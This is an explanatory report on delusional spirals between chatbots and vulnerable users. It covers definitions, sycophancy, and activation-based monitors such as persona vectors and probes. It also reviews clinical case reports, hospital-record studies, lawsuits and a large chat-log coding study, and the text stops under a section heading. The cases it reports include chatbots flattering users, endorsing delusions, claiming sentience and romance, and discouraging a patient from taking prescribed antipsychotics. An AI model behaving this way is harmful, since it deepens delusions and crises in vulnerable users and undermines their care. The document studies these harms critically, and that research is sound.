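# Delusional spirals between chatbots and vulnerable users, and whether a model's internal signals could flag them early

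## What a delusional spiral is and how a model's internal state is read

A delusional spiral is a series of exchanges in which a user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief or a crisis. News reports and lawsuits drew wide attention to such cases in 2024 and 2025, and psychiatrists, psychologists and computer scientists have since begun to study them. Some read the transcripts to learn how the conversations escalate. Others study the language model that generates the chatbot's replies, looking for internal numerical signals that might reveal a spiral early.

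In an invented example, a retired surveyor asks a chatbot why people connect the number pi with the winding of rivers, and the chatbot gives a sound answer. He then writes that the connection holds on all four of the old maps he has measured, and the chatbot calls this a remarkable find. Thirty messages later, he wonders whether the rivers could be a kind of script, and the chatbot proposes an alphabet. A friend who teaches geology tells him that four maps prove nothing. When he reports this, the chatbot says that specialists often overlook what an outsider can see. By the end of the month, he is convinced that the rivers carry a message meant for him, and the chatbot is drafting his letter to the national geological survey.

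### Delusion

The surveyor's final belief is false, but many false beliefs are not delusions. The DSM-5, the American handbook of psychiatric diagnosis, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) quotes a longer definition from the same manual, which adds that the person holds the belief despite what almost everyone else believes, and that other members of their culture do not ordinarily accept it.

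Ragy Girgis, a Columbia University psychiatrist interviewed for the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, describes a clinical scale that rates conviction in a belief from 0 to 6. Scores of 1 and 2 are typical of ordinary people with odd ideas, 3 to 5 indicate a problem but leave some doubt, and 6 is a full delusion. On his account, a chatbot does harm mainly by strengthening a person's conviction in an idea they already hold. He regards complete conviction as irreversible, though treatable. Bortolotti and Miyazono, by contrast, hold that conviction can fluctuate after experience, reflection or a challenge from someone else. On either view, there is a strong case for stepping in while the person still has doubts, which is why it matters to catch a spiral early.

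The definition has known problems. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, point out that the traditional marks of a delusion (certainty, incorrigibility, impossible content) can be missing from a real one, and that they don't reliably separate delusions from superstition or conspiratorial thinking. A transcript can show that someone wrote a delusional-sounding message, but it isn't enough for a diagnosis.

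### Why many researchers avoid "AI psychosis"

Psychosis is broader than delusion. Girgis lists four main kinds of psychotic symptom: delusions, hallucinations, disorganised behaviour and disorganised speech. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chatbot cases consist mostly of delusions, often with grandiose or manic features, and typically lack the hallucinations and disordered thought of a primary psychotic illness. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports the same pattern in cases reviewed by the psychiatry researcher Hamilton Morrin and his team. Morrin also co-wrote the Nicholls paper, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

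The popular term is also too broad. Nielsen and Osler discuss one published definition, which counts the onset or worsening of any psychiatric symptom after intense or prolonged use of an AI system. Someone with an anxiety disorder whose worry and insomnia got worse would qualify, even without losing contact with reality. Grouping cases by the subject of the delusion does not help either. People with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may all be convinced that the neighbours are spying on them, and they may need different treatment. A clinician likewise learns little from the fact that patients share a preoccupation with AI.

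The term "AI-induced psychosis" implies that the chatbot started the psychosis. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) summarises a typology with four possible roles for a language model: catalyst of new symptoms, amplifier of existing ones, co-author of a harmful narrative, or object of the delusion. The researcher interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) considers the catalyst role very rare and acknowledges that the terminology is still messy.

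Some researchers therefore use plainer labels. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study of conversations from 19 people who reported harm, write "AI delusions" because the phrase names a symptom and leaves the diagnosis open. Nicholls and colleagues prefer "AI-associated delusions", which also leaves open which way the causation runs. "Spiral" adds the idea of a process that develops over time. Augustin and colleagues use "amplification spiral", a term they take from people who have lived through one. The older term, "AI psychosis", is still in use. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) applies it to a study of hospital records published this October.

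Augustin and colleagues define a delusional spiral narrowly, as persistent false beliefs that a user and a chatbot build up together, and distinguish it from general emotional harm. A wider definition also covers crises, such as suicidal thinking that deepens over a conversation. Girgis grants that such a crisis is technically not psychosis, but he places it under the same heading because he sees the same reinforcement in it.

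### Sycophancy

Much of that reinforcement is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Nicholls and colleagues relay a distinction between two kinds. Agreement sycophancy is open praise and affirmation, such as calling the surveyor's four maps a remarkable find. Perspective sycophancy is less obvious, because the model adopts the user's view of the world and works within it. For example, it can draft the letter to the geological survey without complimenting the user. The two kinds do not always occur together, and which matters more for delusions is an open question.

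Moore and colleagues split sycophancy further into six codes, which are defined behaviours that a reviewer marks as present or absent in a message. The codes cover reflective summaries of what the user said, positive affirmation, dismissal of counterevidence, claims that other people admire the user, claims of grand significance, and claims of a unique bond with the user. They range from nearly harmless to alarming. Summarising what someone has just said is ordinary good manners, and Moore and colleagues warn that several of the codes also appear in conversations that involve no delusion. A high sycophancy reading, whether it comes from text or from inside a model, is therefore weak evidence of a spiral on its own.

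### Role-play, faith and enthusiasm

Moore and colleagues count a message as delusional only if the belief appears genuine, so their rules exclude fiction, jokes, hypotheticals and figures of speech. Writing a story with a chatbot about a talking river, for example, doesn't count. They also exclude sexual role-play unless the user explicitly endorses a delusion, such as the belief that the chatbot is sentient. A conversation can shift from fiction to delusion. One of their participants began by generating fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

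The model also plays roles. According to Augustin and colleagues, a chatbot starts each conversation in the role of a polite, helpful assistant, and a user can coax it into another role, deliberately or not. The model's role-play is separate from the user's, so a model can be deep in character while the user knows it is a game.

The culture test excludes religious belief from the definition, and Moore and colleagues likewise leave out common religions and astrology. Unusual or solitary beliefs are harder to classify. Psychiatrists call an intense conviction that falls short of delusion an overvalued idea, but they draw the boundary in different places. Kiran and Chaudhury (2009), in *Understanding delusions*, say that a person with an overvalued idea keeps some doubt. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* bases the distinction on whether other people in the person's culture or subculture share the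 belief. Chatbots make this social test harder to apply, because a belief shared by thousands of users starts to look like the belief of a subculture, however it began. Nicholls and colleagues mention online networks, with participants estimated in the thousands, whose members treat chatbot output about consciousness and awakening as revelation.

Enthusiasm is the easiest of the three to confuse with a spiral, because the two can look identical in writing for a long time. An amateur with a theory about rivers may write in capitals at two in the morning for weeks. The person's response to contrary evidence is a better guide. An enthusiast can usually say what would change his mind, and drops or revises the theory when enough evidence contradicts it. Someone in a spiral treats that evidence as further proof, often with the chatbot's help. A reviewer needs a stretch of conversation to see this,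 since one message rarely contains both the challenge and the response.

### Activations, directions and projections

A chatbot's model produces each reply from the text of the conversation so far, up to a limit called the context window. Nicholls and colleagues put the original ChatGPT's window at about 3,000 words, so the start of a conversation soon fell outside it. Some current models can take in more than a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

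The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises a token's list based on the tokens that came before it. A token may have several thousand activations at one layer, and together they define a point in a space with that many dimensions. Reading them requires access to the running model, which outside researchers generally lack for commercial chatbots.

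A direction is a vector in that space along which some property of the model's behaviour varies. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to find one for a character trait. An automated procedure writes prompts that draw out the trait and prompts that draw out its opposite, then records the model's activations for both sets of responses. The persona vector is the difference between the two sets of activations. Anthropic's researchers extracted vectors for sycophancy, "evil" and making up facts, among other traits. To test the vectors, they added each one to the activations while the model was writing. Adding the sycophancy vector made the model flatter the user, which is evidence that the vector influences the behaviour and isn't only correlated with it. Researchers have also found directions for broader properties, such as the Assistant Axis, which runs from the average of many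 role-played characters to the model's default assistant character.

A projection is a single number that says how far an activation lies along a direction. To compute it, multiply the activation and the direction entry by entry and add up the products. This is the dot product:

p = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

where h is the activation and v is the direction, scaled to length 1.

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that a model's activations average (4, 5) over sycophantic replies and (1, 1) over plain ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Early in the surveyor's conversation the activation is (2, 1), and its projection onto this direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Forty turns later the activation is (3, 4), and its projection is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.0. The average plain reply projects to 1.4 and the average sycophantic one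 to 6.4, so the conversation has moved from near the plain average to nearly three-quarters of the way to the sycophantic one.

An activation of (6, −2) also projects to 2.0, although it is far from (2, 1), because a projection discards everything at right angles to its direction. If a spiral changes the model's state only at right angles to the chosen direction, the projection won't change.

The appeal of internal signals is their timing. Anthropic found that a persona vector becomes active before the response begins, so a reading at the end of the prompt predicts the character of the reply. The experiment used two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied the trait through written instructions that encouraged or discouraged it. A slow change over hundreds of turns with a distressed person is much harder to detect. A reading taken just before a reply also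 gives, by itself, only one message of warning.

### Comparing two monitors

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, using examples that people or another system have labelled. The simplest kind learns the direction in those activations that best separates the labelled groups, so it may detect something that merely accompanies a spiral, such as talk of physics. A transcript classifier scores a conversation's text for a behaviour or risk, and is often a language model following written instructions.

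Both kinds of monitor produce scores, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score raises a flag. A check that Moore and colleagues ran on their own text-reading annotator illustrates the usual measures of the result. They drew 280 messages at random, ten for each of their 28 codes, and human raters found the relevant code in 25 of them. The annotator flagged 49 messages, 19 of them correctly.

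- Recall is the share of true cases that a monitor catches, here 19 of 25, or 76%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 19 of 49, or 39%. It falls as true cases become rarer, even if the monitor stays the same.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags, here 30 of 255, or about 12%. The unit matters: a monitor that checks every message has many chances to misfire in one conversation, so its rate per conversation is usually well above its rate per message.
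- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation.

AUROC summarizes performance over every possible threshold, including many that would flag too many people to be usable. AUROC computed on whole conversations also doesn't measure when in a conversation the flag would come, so a monitor with an excellent AUROC could still flag a conversation only on its last day.

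The two monitors can be compared fairly only when they produce false alarms equally often, because anyone can make a monitor flag sooner by lowering its threshold and accepting more false alarms. An engineer could set each threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of harmless conversations, then run both monitors on the same spirals and record the turn at which each first raises a flag. The difference between those turns is the lead time. The monitor that reads the model's internal signal may not flag first, because the model computes its activations from the same conversation that the transcript classifier reads, and a good enough classifier might pick up every warning from the text. Whether the internal signal can flag a delusional spiral in fewer turns at an equal false-alarm rate is therefore an empirical question.

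## The documented cases and what each kind of record can prove

Testing whether a monitor can catch a spiral early requires records of real spirals that are detailed enough to show where each conversation became delusional. Only a few people have shared their complete chatbot conversations. For most other cases, the only record is a line in a psychiatrist's notes, an interview months later, or a few quotations in a lawsuit.

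### A full transcript

In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in the New York Times on Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian who had come to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had discovered a new form of mathematics. ChatGPT also led him to believe that the technology underpinning the world was in imminent danger. The conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, according to Fortune (2025). He broke free of these beliefs after about three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. He told the Times that he felt betrayed and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder. That November he sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as part of a group of lawsuits alleging that the chatbot had caused mental health crises and deaths. OpenAI told NPR (2026) that the cases were "an incredibly heartbreaking situation".

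Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI for four years, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission, as Futurism reported, and ran automated classifiers over them. Because every message is available in order, readers can check what ChatGPT wrote, and whether it or Brooks raised an idea first, without relying on Brooks's memory. An engineer can also run a monitor over such a transcript and note the turn at which it raises a flag.

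The transcript is much weaker evidence about Brooks himself. Press reports say he had no history of mental illness, but a chat log can't confirm that and reveals little about his health. Three hundred hours in roughly a month is about ten hours a day, so he must have cut back on other things.

### Clinical reports with chat logs

Clinicians can supply the missing history. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, "Ms. A", who took an antidepressant and a prescription stimulant for depression, anxiety and ADHD. She had never been psychotic or manic. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

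After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Some of her queries were mundane, but in others she tried to find out whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". During another sleepless night she gave the chatbot more details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". GPT-4o first warned her that it could never replace him and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. It then listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

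Several hours later a psychiatric hospital admitted her, agitated and convinced she could communicate with her brother. Doctors withheld the stimulant and gave her antipsychotics, and she went home a week later without the delusions. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She returned to ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5, and found the new model "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, short of sleep again after air travel, she once more believed she was in contact with her brother. She spent three days in hospital and recovered.

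Pierre told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the idea arose only during the night of immersive chatbot use and that "there was no precursor". The case report differs slightly, because Ms. A had already been asking about an AI version of her brother before that night. Asking was not itself delusional, and the logs show her question becoming a belief while the chatbot's replies moved from caution to reassurance. The logs establish that sequence better than a later interview could have.

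A British case shows the same mixture of caution and encouragement. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total and talked at length with GPT-4o. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it. GPT-4o gave him some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But it also wrote, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed", and played down the possibility that he was manic.

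After he reached hospital, GPT-4o discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug and said the chatbot's advice had influenced his decision. This is the most concrete effect of a chatbot in these clinical reports, since it concerns a particular decision rather than the origin of a belief. Doctors detained him under mental health law and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. His psychotic symptoms faded over the following weeks, and his mood was stable by the end of a later voluntary stay in a private unit.

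Shah and Morrin had a transcript from the patient that ran from the aftermath of the drug use to his wait in the emergency department. They found no request in it for flattery or support, but they note that he may have made one in a separate chat they couldn't see. Even a complete log of one conversation can therefore omit instructions that shaped it.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports a longer log, in which a 13-year-old girl exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over the three months before she reached hospital. The chatbot told her that a boy she liked returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived with delusions and hallucinations, but she also had a fever and fluctuating confusion, and had not slept for a week. The log shows that the grandiose suggestions came before the crisis, but it can't rule out a physical illness.

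Such reports are also few, and clinicians write up the cases they find striking. Pierre has seen only a handful of cases, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

### Psychiatric notes

Hospital records cover far more patients, but usually without the conversations. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2025) looked for signs of harm in the records of a large Danish psychiatric service. The study screened nearly 54,000 patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the search found 181 notes about chatbots in the records of 126 patients, 38 of whom had used chatbots in ways that may have done harm. Worsened delusions were the main problem, and some notes suggested worsening mania,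 suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

Østergaard reads the findings as support for his group's hypothesis that chatbots can significantly harm people with mental illness. The notes support a weaker claim, because clinicians wrote them after hearing about the chatbot from a patient or relative and often could not check what the chatbot had written. The findings also leave out patients who never mentioned their chatbot.

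In an American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for AI-related keywords and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters sorted the 73 who remained. Twenty-eight had used a chatbot in a way that worsened their psychosis, 17 had used one harmlessly, for example to get recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

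Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 (60.7%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the harmless users and 29% of patients who only had delusions about AI.

Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The raters classed the chatbot as an "amplifier" of existing symptoms for 18 patients and as a "catalyst" of new symptoms in a previously healthy person for only three. Six more had made the AI an object of their delusions. These cases don't show that chatbots made 17 healthy people psychotic, because someone can have a first psychotic episode after years of depression, or after months of early symptoms that nobody recognised.

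The existence of the main group can't show that chatbots worsen psychosis, because Bergson and colleagues defined that group by worsening. The raters assigned no patient to the "co-author" category, perhaps because progress notes rarely record conversations with a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that include chat logs.

### Interviews

Interviews can reach people who never saw a psychiatrist. For the Stanford study *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said they had been through a spiral. Many had started with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration on a theory. Several came to see the chatbot as sentient or alive. Some acted on their beliefs by contacting outsiders or pursuing patents. Participants also described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships.

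These accounts are the best source on what a spiral feels like and what people did away from the screen, but they are less reliable on timing. Participants looked back after deciding they had been in a spiral, which may well affect which exchanges they remember as turning points. With nine volunteers and no comparison group, the study also can't show that drifting from using a chatbot for work to using it for emotional support is unusual, since many people may do the same without harm.

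A larger collection has a similar weakness. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a Canadian support and advocacy organisation, had gathered almost 450 stories by June 2026. The project's founder says that only about 5% of the conversations began with someone seeking therapy, but people chose to submit their stories, so the sample is not representative. The project also supplied material to Moore and colleagues for their study of 19 people's chats, so agreement between the stories and the study is not fully independent confirmation.

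### Lawsuits

A complaint can contain genuine chat logs, but the plaintiff's lawyers choose the passages. John Jacquez, a 34-year-old Californian, is suing OpenAI over what he describes as months of psychosis brought on by GPT-4o. Futurism interviewed him and reported on his complaint. Jacquez had schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychotic symptoms with episodes of abnormal mood, and had been hospitalized three times before the events in the suit. He says he was stable from 2019 to 2024.

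Jacquez says he asked ChatGPT for feedback on a "mathematical cosmology", and that it praised the work while his family objected. He went into hospital in September 2024. He says he was already in active psychosis in April 2025, when OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. Transcripts in the suit show ChatGPT claiming within a day that it was a conscious being named Amari and that his cosmology had brought it to life. He stopped sleeping, harmed himself and threatened suicide, and his family called the police. He then had about four weeks of hospital and intensive outpatient care.

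In May 2025 he told ChatGPT that he had seen the Virgin Mary while in hospital and short of sleep. According to the filing, it replied, "That vision was not hallucination — it was revelation". He says he began to doubt his beliefs in August, when OpenAI briefly replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and the chatbot's manner changed.

The claim that GPT-4o caused these events is still an allegation. When Futurism's story ran, in the week of the filing, OpenAI had not replied to its request for comment and no court had weighed the evidence. If the transcripts are authentic, they are strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote on particular days, but much weaker evidence of how typical those replies were of the whole conversation.

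On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that GPT-4o fed his delusions over several months, telling him that people he knew were trying to assassinate him and eventually that his mother had tried to kill him. According to Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Massachusetts*, an announcement by the estate's lawyers, he asked for a clinical evaluation and ChatGPT put his "Delusion Risk Score" at "Near zero". The announcement's title places the deaths in Massachusetts, but they happened in Greenwich, Connecticut.

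Soelberg's earlier history complicates the claim. The estate's complaint itself mentions a divorce and alcohol abuse. *KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on a 56-year-old Connecticut man, evidently Soelberg, who had also attempted suicide. A psychiatrist who reviewed the man's chats saw the typical course of a psychosis, with feelings of persecution and religious delusions. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT first confirmed Soelberg's suspicions and later introduced new delusions. Only the full transcript could settle that, by showing whether Soelberg or ChatGPT raised each idea first.

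OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the estate's suit because the family had filed a separate one in state court on behalf of Adams's estate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He found the two suits different enough to proceed side by side, and the state court has since joined Adams's case with a dozen others against OpenAI. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

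Other lawsuits over deaths concern suicide without any clear delusion. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life, and their complaint cites flags from OpenAI's moderation system. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Did the chatbot start, amplify or merely record the episode?

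Many cases have a rival explanation in prior illness, lost sleep or drugs. Each can be checked against the timeline.

Prior illness weakens the claim that a chatbot started a user's problems, but the chatbot may still have made them worse. Jacquez had a psychotic disorder long before GPT-4o existed, so his case is at most a relapse. Brooks's case is the hardest to explain by prior illness. However, Pierre and colleagues warn that people the press describes as previously well may have had risk factors that only a careful clinical history would find, such as a mild mood disorder or a long-standing interest in the paranormal. Vulnerability also doesn't rule out a trigger. The psychiatrist interviewed in Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* says that psychosis often begins when an already vulnerable person goes through something like a bereavement or takes a strong drug for the first time.

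The effects of lost sleep are harder to separate from those of the chatbot, because sleep loss can cause mania, be a symptom of it, or result from chatting all night. The order of events helps a little. Ms. A's long on-call shift came before her first conversation, so the chatbot can't have caused that sleep loss, though it may have prolonged it the following night. In Jacquez's account, he stopped sleeping after ChatGPT declared itself conscious, but he was already psychotic by then, so the order doesn't show that the chatbot caused his sleep loss.

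The evidence that drugs, rather than the chatbot, were the cause is strongest in the British case. Shah and Morrin consider drug use the likelier cause and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. Ms. A had taken a prescription stimulant and lost sleep before both of her episodes.

Some psychiatrists suspect that chatbots often supply only the theme of a delusion. Akanksha Dadlani, a Stanford psychiatrist, told Live Science that delusions have long featured the technology of their day, from radio to the internet. That explanation fits patients who have delusions about AI without using it, but it fits Ms. A's first episode badly because GPT-4o, unlike a radio, answered her for a whole night. Pierre and colleagues conclude from her logs that the chatbot helped form the delusion. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, is more cautious and says the existing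 reports can't establish that chatbots cause or even worsen psychosis.

Switching chatbots or stopping use provides a rough natural experiment, with mixed results. Brooks recovered with help from Gemini, and Jacquez says his doubts began when GPT-5 arrived. Ms. A relapsed while using GPT-5, in an episode that Pierre and colleagues say arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. The British patient improved while off ChatGPT, but he was also off drugs, sleeping again and, for part of that time, taking an antipsychotic. The best-supported conclusion is that chatbots amplify delusions, and the evidence is strongest where a log shows the replies reinforcing a belief as it grew. No single case proves that a chatbot started a psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.

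## What coding 391,562 messages showed about escalation

Jared Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They checked each log for the same set of behaviours to learn which ones recur from spiral to spiral, which a single case can't show. They released the study in March 2026 and published it later that year at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness and accountability. The logs came from real users, whereas the team's previous work had been "in simulation", Moore, the first author, told Futurism.

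### The participants and their logs

Many of the logs came through the Human Line Project, and others came from people who had appeared in widely read news stories. Only four participants gave their age and sex. They were three men and one woman, all between 30 and 55.

The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One participant accounts for 121,415 of the messages, nearly a third, while five participants supplied one conversation each. Half of the conversations have 14 messages or fewer, and the longest has 5,067.

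About half of the logs feature a new pseudoscientific theory, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half feature the idea that the AI is sentient. Six include rituals, such as a special greeting one user invented to check that each new session had reached the same chatbot "identity". Several users began with an ordinary request. One wanted career advice, moved on to spirituality and romance, and eventually planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another discussed physics, got a wrong explanation from the chatbot, and came to believe they had invented a way to see the future. One participant, who had come to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

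*AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes the typical escalation. A user raises a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea, and the chatbot affirms it, sometimes helps to build on it, and adds intimate reassurance. It rarely pushes back the way a friend or therapist would. This description comes from reading whole transcripts. Counting behaviours message by message can test parts of it, such as how often the chatbot affirmed the user, but the counts alone don't show how a belief grew.

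The logs also have gaps. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a branching tree, because a user can edit an earlier message or ask for a new reply. Moore and colleagues kept one branch of each tree, normally the one the user had open last. If someone rejected three cautious replies and kept a fourth that flattered him, the analysis would include only the fourth. The team also left out hidden system messages, which can influence a reply.

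### From 53 codes to 28

Moore and colleagues started with 53 codes, based partly on common clinical types of delusion, and reduced the list to 28. Eight of these cover delusional content, eight self-harm or violence, six sycophancy, four romantic or platonic attachment, and two the user's isolation and mental health diagnoses.

A language model coded the messages because people couldn't check nearly 400,000 of them for each of 28 codes. For each code, the model received the definition with examples, the message to judge, and the three messages that came before. It returned a short reason, supporting quotations, and a score from 0 to 10. A code counted as present only if the score reached a cutoff of 7 or 9, depending on the code.

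With three messages of context, an annotator can catch an obvious claim such as "I'm self-aware" but can't follow a belief that took weeks to form. If the surveyor in the earlier example wrote "The letter is in the post", the annotator would not know what the letter said.

To check the annotator, the team drew 560 messages: for each code, ten that the annotator had flagged and ten chosen at random. Three of seven human raters judged each message without seeing the annotator's answer. All seven had co-written the study and knew the definitions well, so agreement among outsiders might be lower.

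The team measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was .613 among the human raters and .566 between the model annotator and the human majority, so the model was nearly as consistent with the raters as they were with each other. It matched the majority on 77.9% of messages.

The annotator missed only 8 of the 191 messages in which the raters found the code, but wrongly flagged 116 of the other 369. Part of that excess arose because half of the sample consisted of messages it had already flagged. But it also over-flagged in the random half, as the earlier worked example of recall and precision showed. Many of the study's percentages are therefore probably too high, and some are much less reliable than others.

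### How common each behaviour was

The table gives the main results and how many of the annotator's flags the human majority confirmed in the check. The percentages are averages across participants, so a person with 125 messages counts as much as one with 121,415.

| Behaviour | Share of the speaker's messages | Flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
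| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot summarises what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
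| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |

The sentience figure is among the most reliable. The raters largely agreed on what counted, and they confirmed nearly all of the annotator's flags. The figure for grand significance is weak because the raters confirmed fewer than a third of the flags and barely agreed with each other. If that confirmation rate held for all the logs, the true share would be about 12% rather than 37.5%. Thirteen messages are too few for a precise correction, but the 37.5% figure is still unreliable.

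The check was least informative about the code for dismissing counterevidence, which is perhaps the most useful one for telling a spiral from ordinary enthusiasm. The annotator applied this code to 2.7% of chatbot messages. When the raters reviewed 20 messages for it, the majority found no true example, and they agreed with each other slightly less often than chance would predict. Many of the messages the annotator flagged sounded triumphant ("It's proof") but didn't mention any contrary evidence. The study therefore can't establish how often the chatbots explained such evidence away, although the transcripts contain clear instances. For example, one user shared articles and comments from people they knew arguing against AI sentience, and the chatbot dismissed them.

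The chatbots endorsed delusions in 29.4% of their messages, almost twice the rate at which users expressed them. The difference may partly reflect length, since a chatbot's reply is usually much longer than the message it answers and so has more chances to meet a definition. The rates alone therefore don't show whether the chatbots were leading. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model of the exchanges to study how users and chatbots influence each other.

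The March version of the study gives the share of chatbot messages with any sycophantic code as over 70% in one place and over 80% in another. The summary accompanying the published version gives over 70%, which is the figure to use. That summary also lists summarising the user's words as the most common sycophantic behaviour, but affirmation was far more common in the study's own counts.

The second is the finding that more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion. This category includes any message with a metaphysical theme, such as awakening, souls or astrology, whether or not anyone expressed a false belief. It is therefore broader than Futurism suggested when it reported that nearly half of the messages contained ideas "contrary to shared reality". The 15.5% figure for users is closer to what a psychiatrist would want to know.

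### What tended to follow a romantic message

To look for patterns in the order of messages, Moore and colleagues measured how often one code appeared at least once in the three messages after a message with another code. They compared that rate with the rate they would expect in any three messages.

The paper reports that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. But these multiples are ratios of odds, which for common behaviours are much larger than the ratios of probabilities. The annotator found romantic interest in 45,086 chatbot messages, about 11.5% of all messages in the logs. At that rate, the chance of finding at least one in any three messages is 1 − (1 − 0.115)³, or about 31%, which is the same as odds of 0.44 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 7.4 gives about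 3.3 to 1, or a chance of roughly 77%. On this estimate, the chatbot was still about two and a half times as likely to express romantic interest after the user did.

This doesn't show that the user's message caused the chatbot's, because romantic messages cluster in certain people's conversations. If the chatbot sent about half of all messages, roughly 23% of its messages were romantic. The figure is 9.1% when each participant counts equally, so the heaviest users must have received a disproportionate share. In a conversation that is already romantic, the chatbot is likely to send a romantic message soon after any message from the user. A fairer baseline would be how often the chatbot sent romantic messages in the same conversation shortly before the user's message.

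The link between romance and sentience also comes partly from overlapping definitions. A chatbot that writes "I love you" meets the definition of romantic interest, and the codebook also lists that sentence as an example of claiming an emotion, which counts as a claim of sentience. Some of the 3.9-fold increase may therefore come from single sentences that received both codes.

Users were less likely to express a delusion after a romantic message, with odds 0.4 times the baseline. Moore and colleagues noticed two groups in the transcripts that may explain this. Some participants treated the chatbot as a partner in discovering fantastical technologies, while others had a romantic or erotic relationship with it. A monitor built to detect one kind of spiral could miss the other.

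The study also gives two counts of users who expressed romantic interest, 19 and 15. Both can be right, because 19 refers to logs with any such message and 15 matches the number of participants with at least five. The stricter count is safer because the annotator sometimes flags messages wrongly.

### Why longer conversations don't prove that romance keeps people talking

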